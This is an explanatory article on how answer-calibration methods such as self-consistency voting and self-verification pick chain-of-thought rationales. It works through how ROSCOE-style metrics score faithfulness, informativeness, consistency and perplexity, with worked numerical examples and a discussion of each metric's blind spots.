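# Measuring faithfulness, informativeness and perplexity of chain-of-thought rationales after answer calibration

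## What is answer calibration, and which rationale does it leave the reader?

Answer calibration post-processes one or more lines of reasoning from a large language model to obtain a final answer. On arithmetic and common-sense problems, these models tend to do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Those steps can contain errors, and they may differ from one attempt to the next. Calibration methods use that variation. Some collect several attempts and take the answer most of them agree on, while others check the attempts and keep the one that does best.

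Researchers usually judge answer calibration methods by accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, but users often see the reasoning too. In *Towards A Unified View of Answer Calibration for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore also scored the text that remained after calibration for faithfulness and informativeness (how closely it keeps to the problem), consistency (whether it contradicts itself or the problem) and perplexity (how predictable its wording is). In their experiments, calibration mostly raised accuracy and weakened most of the text scores. Interpreting this result requires knowing which text they scored, which depends on how each method works and whether it selects a text at all.

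### Paths, steps and rationales

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. In their few-shot form, the user places a few solved problems before the new question, each with its reasoning written out, and the model continues in the same way. In the zero-shot form, which Kojima and colleagues proposed the same year, the user replaces the solved problems with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". The choice affects the reasoning text as well as the answer, because only the solved problems set a pattern for the layout and length of the reasoning.

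The output has the same parts whichever form the user chooses. A path is one line of reasoning from the question to a final answer. A step is one sentence or stage within a path. The rationale is the path's reasoning text, which the reader sees beside the answer.

The number of different paths a model produces for a question depends on how it picks tokens. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give essentially the same path. With sampling, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Repeated sampling gives paths that differ in wording, in the order of the steps and sometimes in the answer. Both calibration methods described below start from a set of these sampled paths.

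The running example is an arithmetic problem from the appendix of Deng and colleagues. Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the problem is to find how many remain. The solution in the appendix is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 - 35 = 39. It is a hand-written example for few-shot prompts, so it does not show how a model answers the question. The three paths in the following table are invented.

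| Invented path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound path | Leah and her sister had 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates. | They ate 35 of them. | That leaves 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Slip path | Leah and her sister had 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates. | They ate 35 of them. | That leaves 74 − 35 = 49. | 49 |
| Lucky path | Leah and her sister had 32 + 42 = 64 chocolates. | They ate 35 of them. | That leaves 39. | 39 |

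The slip path reasons correctly until it makes a mistake in the last subtraction. The lucky path gets a sum wrong but still gives the right answer, which does not follow from the preceding text because 64 − 35 is 29. When scored by accuracy, the lucky path is a success and the slip path is a failure, although each contains one false equation.

### What counts as answer calibration

Deng and colleagues divide multi-step reasoning into path generation, which produces one or more reasoning paths, and answer calibration, which then operates on those paths. They classify calibration methods by whether they break paths into individual steps (step-level) or not (path-level), and by whether they work on one path or several. With one path, a step-level method repairs faulty steps, while a path-level method has the model revise the whole rationale. With several paths, a step-level method looks for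 the path with the most correct steps or combines correct steps from different paths, while a path-level method relies on agreement among the final answers.

The number of paths is the more important criterion for a reader of the rationale, because repair and revision produce a new text, while selection among several paths only changes which of the model's original rationales the reader gets. Deng and colleagues tested only selection, and they list single-path methods among the things they did not analyse. Rewriting therefore cannot have caused any change in the text scores in their experiments.

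In machine learning, "calibration" has an older and more common meaning, which Deng and colleagues distinguish from answer calibration in an appendix. Model calibration, or probability calibration, concerns the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Answer calibration, they write, is in most cases closer to answer correction, since it aims to replace a wrong initial output with a right one. A method can do this without making the model less overconfident.

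The vote count used to choose an answer can also help estimate confidence in it, although the two tasks are separate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that the share of sampled paths agreeing with the winning answer correlates strongly with accuracy, and they suggest using a low share as a sign of low confidence.

### Self-consistency voting

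Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency as a replacement for greedy decoding. The procedure has three steps. The user prompts the model with chain-of-thought examples. The model then samples a number of paths, 40 per question in the main experiments of the paper. Finally, a small parser reads the answer off each path (in arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is"), and the most frequent answer wins. With N paths, and with Aᵢ for the answer of path i, the method returns the answer a that maximises

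Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ = a], summed over i = 1, …, N,

where the bracketed term equals 1 if path i ends in the answer a and 0 if it does not.

Voting assumes that a hard problem usually has several correct lines of reasoning, which all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. It fails when a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples. The assumption held well enough on the models of 2022 for voting to raise the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Voting also requires answers that a parser can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues note that extending it to open-ended text would require some measure of whether two outputs agree.

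The formula contains only answers. Wang and colleagues treat the rationale as a latent variable that is "optional and only used to reach the final answer". Taking the majority over the answers sums out the rationales, which they call "marginalizing". In the Leah example, 39 wins the vote two to one. One vote for 39 came from the sound path and the other from the lucky path, and the procedure gives no reason to print one rather than the other.

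A system that displays reasoning next to a voted answer therefore needs a rule for choosing which path to show. It could pick one of the agreeing paths at random, the shortest one, or the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Results in the same paper give some reason to doubt that choosing by probability would achieve much. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by its path's length-adjusted probability and got 74.1 percent accuracy on GSM8K with PaLM-540B, practically the same as with the plain vote. They explain that the adjusted probabilities of different paths are very close, so the model separates correct from incorrect solutions poorly. A rule that ranks the winning rationales by probability would rely on those small differences. An older procedure, sample-and-rank, returns a rationale with its answer because it selects the single most probable path, but it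 improved accuracy much less than voting did on the GPT-3 model where Wang and colleagues compared the two.

Paths that agree on the right answer can still contain false claims, as some of the paper's examples show. Asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM-540B produced a path that correctly answered no but cited two population figures, neither of which is exactly right, according to the paper. Another question is about the month in which Florida has the most sunlight energy available. The paper prints two sampled paths with the correct answer, June. One relies on the claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun on June 21, and the other on the claim that Florida is closer to the Sun during June. Both claims are false, since the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and Florida's June sunlight is due to the tilt of the Earth's axis. The greedy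 path, which the vote overruled, placed the Earth's closest approach in December, which is nearly true but led to the wrong answer. If all the agreeing paths resembled the two in the paper, no rule for choosing among them would give the reader a sound explanation.

Deng and colleagues describe path-level calibration as selecting "the reasoning path" with the most consistent answer, but several paths can share that answer. With ten samples of an easy problem, all ten may reach it. The paper reports text scores for voted answers, so some text must have been scored, perhaps one winning path or an average over several. It states no rule for this, so readers would have to look for one in the released code. A different rule could have changed the text scores without changing the accuracy.

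### Self-verification

Voting gives every reasoning path equal weight. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model tests each candidate answer by working backwards from it. The first stage, forward reasoning, is ordinary chain-of-thought sampling; the experiments sampled five candidates per question. The second stage, backward verification, works as follows on an arithmetic problem.

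1. The model rewrites the question and a candidate answer as one declarative sentence. For the answer 39 in the Leah example this gives "They have 39 pieces left in total", which joins the facts of the problem as an additional condition.
2. A program finds the numbers in the original problem and replaces one of them with X. The problem now begins "Leah had X chocolates and her sister had 42", ends with the new condition, and asks for the value of X.
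3. The model solves for X with a chain of thought of its own. From 39 left and 35 eaten it recovers a total of 74, and from 74 less 42 it recovers 32.
4. The program compares the result with the number it had hidden and counts a match as one point.
5. It repeats the test for every number in the problem, and ten times for each, since a single trial would leave many candidates with equal scores. The candidate with the most points becomes the final answer.

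The Leah problem contains three numbers, so a candidate answer can earn up to 30 points. With 39 as the candidate, the model can recover all three numbers. With 49, the answer from the path with the slip, correct algebra gives 42 for Leah's chocolates instead of 32 and also misses the other two numbers. The wrong answer earns points only when the model makes a mistake while working backward that happens to give the original number.

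Hiding every number in turn guards against irrelevant facts. Weng and colleagues give the example of a problem that lists a worker's hours on Friday, Saturday and Sunday but asks only about her weekend earnings. The Friday hours can't be worked out from those earnings, so the test that hid them scored 0, although the candidate answer was correct. The test that hid the Saturday hours scored 8. If the program had hidden only one number, chosen at random, it might have picked the Friday hours.

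For questions without convenient numbers to hide, the model does a simpler check. It reads all the conditions together with the candidate answer and judges whether they are true or false, and the score is the number of times it answers "true". (The printed formula swaps the names of the two checks, so this description follows the paper's text.) On arithmetic tasks, the true-or-false check generally did worse than hiding numbers. In one appendix example, the model miscalculated during the true-or-false check and rejected a correct answer about lemons that had passed the hidden-number test.

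On GSM8K questions where the candidates included both correct and wrong answers, self-verification's backward check picked a correct answer in 58.9 percent of cases, against 35.7 percent for a random pick. The check is therefore informative, but it fails on about two in five of the questions where its choice matters. The model tested was a 2022 OpenAI model that was given a few worked examples of checking but no training for the task. Later work trains models to check themselves, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this improves both reliability and efficiency.

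### Two descriptions of the same method

Deng and colleagues use self-verification as their example of step-level calibration. They say the method verifies "intermediate-step answers" and returns the path with the most correct ones. But the procedure Weng and colleagues use, described above, checks only the final answer against the original problem, without examining the steps that led to it. They acknowledge as a limitation that the method deals with conclusions and is therefore not suited to evaluating the model's reasoning process.

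Part of the confusion may come from Weng and colleagues' statement that their score comes from evaluating "each step during the backward verification phase". Those steps are part of the check. In the Leah example, they are the lines in which the model solves for X, and they appear in none of the three paths.

The discrepancy may make little difference to accuracy, but it matters a good deal for the rationale text. Under the backward check, the sound path and the lucky path both lead to the sentence "They have 39 pieces left in total" and hence to the same hidden-number problems, so any difference in their scores comes from chance in the repeated sampling. The check can reject 49, but it cannot determine which rationale for 39 to print. If the method counts correct steps instead, the sound path earns three and the lucky path two, provided the checker notices that 32 and 42 do not make 64.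 Self-verification in the version of Weng and colleagues thus selects an answer, as voting does, and several rationales may lead to that answer. The version that Deng and colleagues describe selects a path, though ties remain possible.

The paper does not make clear which of the two procedures produced the rationales it scores, so its label "step-level" calls for care. An effect of choosing paths by the quality of their steps would be a different finding from an effect of choosing answers by working backwards.

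The backward check also generates solutions for X, which a system could show the reader. They would explain why the answer passed the check, but not how the model arrived at the answer.

### One score for both methods

Deng and colleagues combine the two approaches in a single formula. Each path receives the score

D = α · n/N + (1 − α) · m/M,

and the final answer is the answer of the path with the highest D. The symbols have the following meanings.

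- N is the number of sampled paths, 10 in their experiments.
- n is the number of those paths that end in the same answer as the path under consideration. It includes the path itself, so it is at least 1.
- M is the maximum number of steps per path, which they set to 3 for the four arithmetic datasets and to 10 for CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. They cut longer paths off at M steps and pad shorter ones.
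- m is the number of correct intermediate steps in the path, from 0 to M.
- α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

The formula reduces to self-consistency at α = 1, where only the vote matters. At α = 0 only the steps matter, which Deng and colleagues equate with self-verification in their step-counting sense. Because of the cut-off at M, a mistake in the fourth step of a path cannot lower its score when M = 3. The Leah solution in their appendix fits this limit exactly because it has three sentences before the line that states the answer.

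One component always prevails when α is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Below the lower threshold, 1 / (M(N − 2)/N + 1), a path with one more correct step than a rival wins, however many votes the rival's answer has. With ten paths, the largest possible lead between two answers is nine votes to one, so α has to be small enough for a single step to outweigh a difference of eight votes. For N = 10 and M = 3, the threshold is 0.294. For M = 10, each step is worth less, and the threshold drops to 0.111. Above the upper threshold, 1 / (1/N + 1), a lead of a single vote beats any advantage in steps. For N = 10, this threshold is 0.909, regardless of M. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on the particular numbers of votes and steps.

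Suppose N = 10 and M = 3. Six paths agree on one answer, and the best of them, path A, has only one correct step. Three paths agree on another answer, and the best of them, path B, has all three steps correct. The tenth path gives a third answer, and its score never exceeds B's. Path A scores 0.6α + (1 − α)/3 and path B scores 0.3α + (1 − α). At α = 0.5, A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.65. At α = 0.8, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.44. B scores higher when α is below about 0.69, and A scores higher above that.

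The weight α therefore determines which rationale the reader gets as well as which answer. At 0.6, the reader gets the minority answer with a rationale whose steps all passed the check, while at 0.8, the reader gets the majority answer with a rationale in which two of the three steps failed. The formula does not show which answer is right. The six agreeing paths might contain the same mistake, or the checker might have marked good steps as bad.

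Such a conflict can arise only if the majority answer lacks a well-checked path. If one of the six agreeing paths had contained three correct steps, it would have scored at least as high as B at α = 0 and higher at every value above zero. Setting α just above 0.909 keeps the majority answer whenever the vote has a clear winner, and uses the step count only to choose among the paths that share that answer. Plain voting has no rule for making this choice. Setting α to exactly 1 also provides none, because all paths with the winning answer then have the same score.

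The three invented Leah paths show how much the choice of rationale depends on the checker. With N = 3 and M = 3, the sound path has n = 2 and m = 3, the lucky path has n = 2 and m = 2, and the slip path has n = 1 and m = 2. The sound path scores highest at every α below 1. But if the checker misses the false sum in the lucky path, that path also gets m = 3. The two paths then tie at every α, and the reader may be given the rationale that says 32 + 42 = 64.

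## How are faithfulness and informativeness scored?

Deng and colleagues took their text scores from *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a suite of 18 metrics that a program computes from the text alone. Golovneva and colleagues point out that nobody knew at the time how often a model's written steps supported its final answer.

In this suite, "faithfulness" means grounding faithfulness, or how closely a rationale's steps match a source text. Many researchers use the same word for causal faithfulness, which is how far a rationale reflects what produced the model's answer. Comparing the rationale with another text cannot establish causal faithfulness.

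### Three texts and four families of metrics

The metrics use up to three texts. The source, s, is the problem statement followed by the question, and it has T sentences. The hypothesis, h, is the rationale being scored, and it has N steps, the last of which is the final answer. The reference, r, is a model solution with K steps. Most of the metrics need no reference, so they also work on problems without a model solution.

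| Family | What its metrics measure | Text scores from this family |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | How well single steps match single sentences or steps of another text | Faithfulness |
| Semantic similarity | How much whole texts resemble each other, and whether steps repeat | Informativeness |
| Logical inference | How likely two sentences are to contradict each other | Step consistency, source consistency |
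| Language coherence | How predictable and grammatical the wording is | Perplexity score |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Deng and colleagues report percentages, so a faithfulness of 88.73 in their results means 0.8873.

### From cosines to a faithfulness score

Both scores rely on an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

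To score one step, the program computes its cosine with every sentence of the source and keeps only the highest. It then adds 1 and divides by 2, which moves the range from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. The result is the alignment score of step i:

r-align(hᵢ → s) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2, with j running over the T source sentences.

The faithfulness score, which Golovneva and colleagues call Faithfulness-Step, is the mean of these values over the N steps:

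F = (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → s).

Suppose the three steps of the sound path in the Leah example have best cosines of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Their alignment scores are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the faithfulness of the path is 0.85.

After the maximum is taken, the calculation only adds and divides, so a reader can recover the average best cosine from the faithfulness score F as 2F − 1. Deng and colleagues report a faithfulness of 88.73 for few-shot prompting on GSM8K before any calibration, which corresponds to an average best cosine of about 0.775. A 0.5-point drop in faithfulness corresponds to a drop of 0.01 in the average best cosine.

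The rescaling also makes the scores look high. A step at right angles to every source sentence has nothing measurable in common with the problem but still gets 0.5. All 30 faithfulness values in the main results of Deng and colleagues lie between 79 and 90. These values are rescaled similarities, not percentages, so 88.73 does not mean "89 percent faithful".

According to Golovneva and colleagues, the score indicates whether the model misread the problem, or whether its reasoning is vague or irrelevant or misuses information. Any of these could lower the similarity, but the formula does not test for them, and a step can also match poorly for good reasons, such as stating a new result. The formula also does not require the steps to cover the whole problem. Each step needs only one good match, so all three steps could resemble the same source sentence and leave the other sentence unused without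 lowering the score.

### Two versions of informativeness

ROSCOE has a step version of informativeness that does measure coverage. Informativeness-Step matches the texts in both directions and averages the two results:

Info-Step = ½ [(1/T) Σₜ r-align(sₜ → h) + (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → s)].

The first term finds, for each source sentence, the most similar step of the rationale. The second term is the faithfulness score. The invented cosines below, for the Leah problem and the sound path, show how the two directions differ.

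| Step of the sound path | Cosine with "Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42." | Cosine with "If they ate 35, how many pieces do they have left in total?" |
|---|---|---|
| Leah and her sister had 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates. | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| They ate 35 of them. | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| That leaves 74 − 35 = 39. | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The highest values in each row give the faithfulness score of 0.85. The highest value in each column is 0.80 for the first source sentence and 0.70 for the second, which gives alignment scores of 0.90 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.875. Info-Step is the average of this mean and the faithfulness score, or 0.8625.

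If the rationale leaves out its middle step, faithfulness stays at 0.85 because the two remaining steps score 0.90 and 0.80. But the best match for the second source sentence drops to 0.60, which lowers both the coverage term and Info-Step to 0.85. An omission can therefore lower Info-Step without changing faithfulness.

Deng and colleagues use the other version, Informativeness-Chain. It treats the whole rationale as one text and the whole source as another, gives each a single vector and compares the two:

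Info-Chain = [1 + cos(h, s)] / 2.

Informativeness compares the two texts as wholes, without matching individual steps or taking a maximum over them. Exchanging the texts gives the same score, so a low score doesn't show whether the rationale left something out or added something. Few-shot prompting on GSM8K has an informativeness of 96.38, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.928. Its faithfulness is lower, at 88.73, but this doesn't mean that the rationales were more informative than faithful, because faithfulness compares single sentences. Two texts about the same problem can be very similar overall even when few of their sentences match closely.

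If faithfulness and informativeness both fall, how much the second drop adds to the first depends on which version of informativeness is used. Half of Info-Step is the faithfulness score, so a drop in faithfulness lowers Info-Step unless coverage improves. Info-Chain does not include the faithfulness score, so a drop in both is not just a result of the arithmetic, although both scores still depend on the same pair of texts and the same embedding model.

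In *Cross-lingual Prompting*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model work through a foreign-language problem in English before solving it, and they scored the rationales with ROSCOE. Compared with the scores for reasoning in the original language, Info-Step rose by 2.8 percent, Info-Chain by 2.5 percent and faithfulness by 1.6 percent. Both versions of informativeness rose here, but the example with the missing step shows that they need not move together.

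Absolute values of Info-Chain also differ between datasets. Golovneva and colleagues inserted repeated steps into correct solutions and looked for a cut-off that would separate the altered solutions from the originals. A cut-off of about 0.95 worked on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, but on EQASC, a set of commonsense questions, it would have flagged nearly all solutions, including the intact ones. This is probably because an EntailmentBank source lists the facts the solution uses, whereas an EQASC source can be just a question, such as where water is likely to form beads. Informativeness scores are therefore comparable only within one dataset, and a lower score on CSQA than on GSM8K is not evidence that a model explains commonsense questions worse.

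### The embedding model

The formulas don't specify which embedding model to use for the cosines. Golovneva and colleagues made one for this purpose by further training SimCSE, an existing sentence-similarity model, on problems paired with a correct solution and a corrupted version of it. The training moved the problem's vector closer to that of the correct solution and away from that of the corrupted one. The cosine therefore carries some information about whether the reasoning is intact, as well as about its topic.

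Deng and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an off-the-shelf, general-purpose embedding model, so their scores use ROSCOE's formulas but not its trained embeddings. The substitution probably matters most for informativeness, because in the tests of Golovneva and colleagues, the extra training improved the detection of inserted errors for nearly all metrics, and most of all for Info-Chain.

### Problem statement or model solution?

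A more basic uncertainty about Deng and colleagues' scores is which text they used as s. In ROSCOE, the source is the problem statement. Deng and colleagues call s the "source ground truth rationale", which would make it a reference solution, and they describe the alignment score as measuring how well a step matches any step "in the ground truth path".

If s is a reference solution, their formulas for faithfulness and informativeness become two other metrics from Golovneva and colleagues' ROSCOE: Reasoning Alignment, the average alignment of the steps with the reference, and Semantic Coverage-Chain, the rescaled cosine between the whole rationale and the whole reference. Neither is called "faithfulness" or "informativeness" in ROSCOE. Qin and colleagues also keep the two kinds of comparison separate, computing faithfulness against the problem and Reasoning Alignment against human-annotated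 solutions.

The experiment supports reading s as a reference solution. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write ground-truth rationales, given the correct answers, for every dataset except GSM8K, which comes with solutions. Their five text-score formulas contain only h and s, so if s were the problem, none of them would use the GPT-4 rationales.

Other passages suggest instead that the source text is the problem statement. The paper describes faithfulness as a test of whether the model "misconstrues the problem statement". It labels source consistency "Within I/O" (input and output) and attributes the falling scores to a weaker match between "the source content and the output path". Some of this language follows ROSCOE closely and may have been copied along with the formulas. The definition and the GPT-4 rationales are somewhat stronger evidence, but the paper's wording does not settle the question.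 The released code should show which text the authors passed to the metric.

The scores mean different things under the two readings. The Leah problem can also be solved by subtracting the 35 chocolates eaten from the sister's 42, which leaves 7, and then adding Leah's 32 to get 39. This solution uses the facts of the problem as fully as the sound path does, so it should score about as well when compared with the problem statement. It should score lower when compared with a model solution that first adds 32 and 42 to get 74, because its intermediate results and order of operations differ. Under the second reading, a drop in "faithfulness" could mean only that the selected rationales were less similar to GPT-4's solutions.

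Answer correctness may also affect the faithfulness score, depending on the reference text, because a model solution contains the right intermediate results and the problem statement does not. Qin and colleagues excluded every sample with a wrong answer when they computed Reasoning Alignment, because completely wrong reasoning can lower it considerably. Deng and colleagues mention no such exclusion. If they compared rationales with model solutions, a method that replaces wrong answers with right ones should raise their faithfulness score, other things being equal. There is little reason to expect accuracy and faithfulness to correlate if they used problem statements instead.

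### What the scores miss

In the Leah example, the sound path and the slip path differ in one digit (39 against 49), and the lucky path gives the first sum as 64 instead of 74. The problem statement contains none of these four numbers, so nothing in a comparison with it favours the true equation. The three paths will have slightly different embeddings, and so slightly different scores, but the formulas do not establish which path scores highest. If the paths were compared with a model solution instead, the correct numbers would at least appear in the reference text. Even then, a general embedding model may hardly separate "74 − 35 = 49" from "74 − 35 = 39", because the two are so similar as text.

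Golovneva and colleagues give a real example of a reasoning step that closely matches the source text but contains a wrong number. A problem lists what five basketball players ate and asks how many ounces of meat they had in total. The last two players ordered vegetarian meals. The model repeated this almost word for word and then added "for a total of 2 ounces of meat". Most of the step copies a source sentence, so its alignment score is likely to be high, even though the added part is false and would make the total wrong.

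Reordering can be just as hard to detect. To test poor prompts, Deng and colleagues followed an earlier study of chain-of-thought prompting and used an incoherent version of the Leah solution. In it, the family eats 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates and keeps 32, then Leah has 74 − 35 = 39 at the start, and the final answer is still 39. Nearly all the names, numbers and phrases of the proper solution are there, but they are attached to the wrong events, so comparing whole texts gives little sign of the error. The same comparison would much more easily detect the irrelevant version from the same appendix, in which Patricia is growing her hair to donate some of it. Grounding scores are therefore poor at detecting bad reasoning on the right subject, though they detect a change of subject well.

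A more serious weakness is that when the source is the problem statement, a rationale can get perfect scores by copying it. If the rationale repeats the problem sentence by sentence, every step has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart, so faithfulness, Info-Step and Info-Chain all equal 1 even though the text contains no reasoning. A correct solution scores below 1 because it has to state things that aren't in the problem, so a higher score is not always better.

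ROSCOE has metrics that would help, but they need a reference solution. Missing Step compares each reference step with the rationale and reports the worst match. A copy of the Leah problem would have nothing close to the step 74 − 35 = 39. Semantic Coverage-Step measures the difference between the rationale's alignment with the source and the reference's. If a good reference has an alignment of 0.85 and the copy has 1.00, the difference is 0.15. The target is therefore the grounding of a good solution, which seems sounder than aiming for the maximum. Deng and colleagues selected neither metric.

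The opposite problem occurs when the reasoning needs a fact that the source lacks. In another example from Golovneva and colleagues, Shelley, from Virginia, is visiting a city with a famous market where they throw the fish, and she goes home next Tuesday. The question is whether she will probably be near the Pacific Ocean this weekend. A reader who knows that the market is in Seattle can say yes. GPT-3 answered no, and one of its steps repeats that Shelley is visiting a city with a famous market and adds "which could be anywhere in the world". This step shares much of its wording with the source. A step that named Seattle would share less and would probably get a lower alignment score, even though the correct answer depends on knowing the city.

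ROSCOE's Hallucination metric accounts for such facts by comparing each step with both the source and a reference solution. For each step, it multiplies the two shortfalls, each equal to 1 minus the alignment, and then subtracts the largest product from 1. Suppose the Seattle step has an alignment of 0.70 with the source and 0.95 with the reference, giving a product of 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. An irrelevant step with an alignment of 0.70 to both gives 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. If each were the worst step of its rationale, the metric would be 0.985 for the first rationale and 0.91 for the second. Faithfulness against the problem would be the same for both steps, because both have an alignment of 0.70 with the source.

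Punctuation can also change the faithfulness score, because the score averages over steps. Suppose the model splits the first step of the sound path into two sentences, one stating that Leah had 32 and her sister 42, and another that they had 74 together. The first restates the problem and might have an alignment of 0.95. The second gives a new number and might have 0.75. The average would then fall from 0.85 over three steps to 0.8375 over four. If both sentences had kept the original step's 0.90, the average would have risen to 0.8625. The reasoning is the same in each case. Info-Chain avoids this problem because it scores the whole text, which hardly changes.

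The line that states the answer has a similar effect. "The answer is 39" does not closely resemble any sentence of the problem. With an alignment of 0.70, it would lower the score of a three-step rationale from 0.85 to 0.8125, but that of a six-step rationale only to about 0.829, so short rationales lose more. Before attributing a difference of this size between sets of rationales to their content, researchers should therefore check whether the sets differ in the number of steps or in how the program split the text.

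### Informativeness as information about the answer

In everyday use, an informative explanation tells the reader something new. A similarity score measures almost the reverse, since repeating the problem raises it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, define informativeness in a way that is closer to the everyday sense. They measure how much new information about the answer a rationale contributes. In its simplest form, such a measure compares how probable a model finds the answer y with and without the rationale:

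gain = log₂ p(y | question, rationale) − log₂ p(y | question).

If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.25 to 0.50, the gain is 1 bit. The gain is 0 if the probability stays the same and negative if it falls. REV uses a stricter baseline than the bare question, a sentence that joins the question and the answer into one statement, so a rationale that only restates the answer should add little or nothing.

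The two kinds of informativeness can rank rationales in opposite order, as the Shelley example shows. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the gain is in its simple form for the answer "yes".

| Rationale | Whole-text cosine with the problem | Info-Chain | Probability of "yes" without and with the rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelley is from Virginia. She is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish. | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 bits |
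| The market where they throw fish is in Seattle. Seattle is near the Pacific. | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.85 bits |

A rationale gets a higher Info-Chain score when it repeats the problem, whereas its information gain is higher when it makes the answer more probable. A fall in Deng and colleagues' informativeness score is therefore not direct evidence that the rationales contributed less to the answers. The score might even fall while useful content increases, if the selected rationales brought in more facts from outside the problem.

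*ReCEval* (Prasad et al., 2023) later extended the idea by applying information gain to the individual steps of a rationale, so a step counts as informative if it helps to reach the answer. *RORA* (Jiang et al., 2024) extended it to address rationales that can make an answer very easy to predict by hinting at it, without explaining anything. The method tries to remove that advantage.

Information gain also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. For the Leah problem, a capable model will give 39 a probability close to 1 before it reads any rationale, so even the sound path's gain is close to zero. The measure works better where a rationale supplies knowledge that the evaluating model does not apply by itself. But false information can produce a gain too, since a rationale that placed the fish market in San Diego would also make "yes" more probable.

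## How are consistency and perplexity scored?

The consistency and perplexity scores also rely on models other than the one that wrote the rationale. For consistency, a classifier estimates how likely two sentences are to contradict each other. For perplexity, GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the rationale.

### The contradiction probability

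A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies how one piece of text relates to another. If the first is true, the second must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). Golovneva and colleagues give examples from existing datasets. "A person rides his bicycle in the sand beside the ocean" entails that a person is on a beach. A scene in which a woman stands behind a laughing child in a swing is neutral towards the claim that a young mother is playing with her daughter, because the woman might not be the child's mother. The claim that the swing is empty would contradict the scene.

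The model gives each of the three classes a probability, and these add up to 1. ROSCOE uses only the probability of contradiction, p-contr. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) had already reduced the problem of consistency in dialogue to NLI and introduced a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels.

Step consistency compares each step of a rationale with every earlier step and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from 1:

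C-step = 1 − max p-contr(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i.

Source consistency compares each of the N steps with each of the T source sentences:

C-source = 1 − max p-contr(hᵢ, sⱼ), with i running from 1 to N and j from 1 to T.

Suppose the classifier gives the sound path in the Leah example a contradiction probability of 0.01 for steps 1 and 2, 0.30 for steps 1 and 3, and 0.02 for steps 2 and 3. Step consistency is then 0.70, which is 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. The two lower values don't affect the score, which would still be 0.70 if both were 0.29. Golovneva and colleagues chose the maximum because they consider the whole argument to have failed if there is a contradiction anywhere in the rationale.

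The uncertainty about the source text s in Deng and colleagues also affects source consistency, although they call s the "source context" when defining this score. If s is a model solution, a correct rationale that solves the problem differently can appear to contradict it. For example, the Leah solution that subtracts first has 7 chocolates left after subtracting 35, while the model solution has 39 left after the same step.

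### The effect of length

Each score depends on a single worst pair, so one false alarm is enough to ruin it, and longer rationales have more pairs that could produce one. A rationale of N steps contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of steps. The following table assumes that there are no real contradictions, that the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 2 percent of comparisons, and that these errors are independent. It also assumes a source of two sentences, as in the Leah problem.

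| Steps | Pairs of steps | Chance of at least one false alarm | Step-source comparisons | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.9% | 6 | 11.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 18.3% | 10 | 18.3% |
| 10 | 45 | 59.7% | 20 | 33.2% |

Longer rationales lower step consistency more than consistency with the source, because the number of step pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the number of source comparisons grows linearly.

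In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A step with odd wording may cause an error in every pair that includes it, so the errors would cluster in fewer rationales than the table suggests. Whether or not the errors are independent, adding a step to a rationale can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, because the old pairs remain and the new ones can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. If one calibration method selects longer rationales than another, its consistency scores may be lower even if its rationales contain no more contradictions.

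### Quantities that change

Arithmetic problems often describe an amount that changes over time. In the standard Leah solution in the appendix of Deng and colleagues' paper, the sisters "had" 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates and, after eating 35, "had" 39 left. These statements would contradict each other if they described the same moment, so a classifier that receives only two sentences at a time has to infer from their wording that they describe different moments. Words such as "originally", "after eating" and "left" help, but the step that explains the change, "They ate 35 of them", may be in neither sentence.

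False alarms of this kind are therefore plausible and would depend on phrasing. For example, "that leaves 39" is probably less likely to trigger one than "they had 39". If the few-shot examples contain harmless wording that could trigger false alarms, the model could repeat it in most of the rationales in an experiment.

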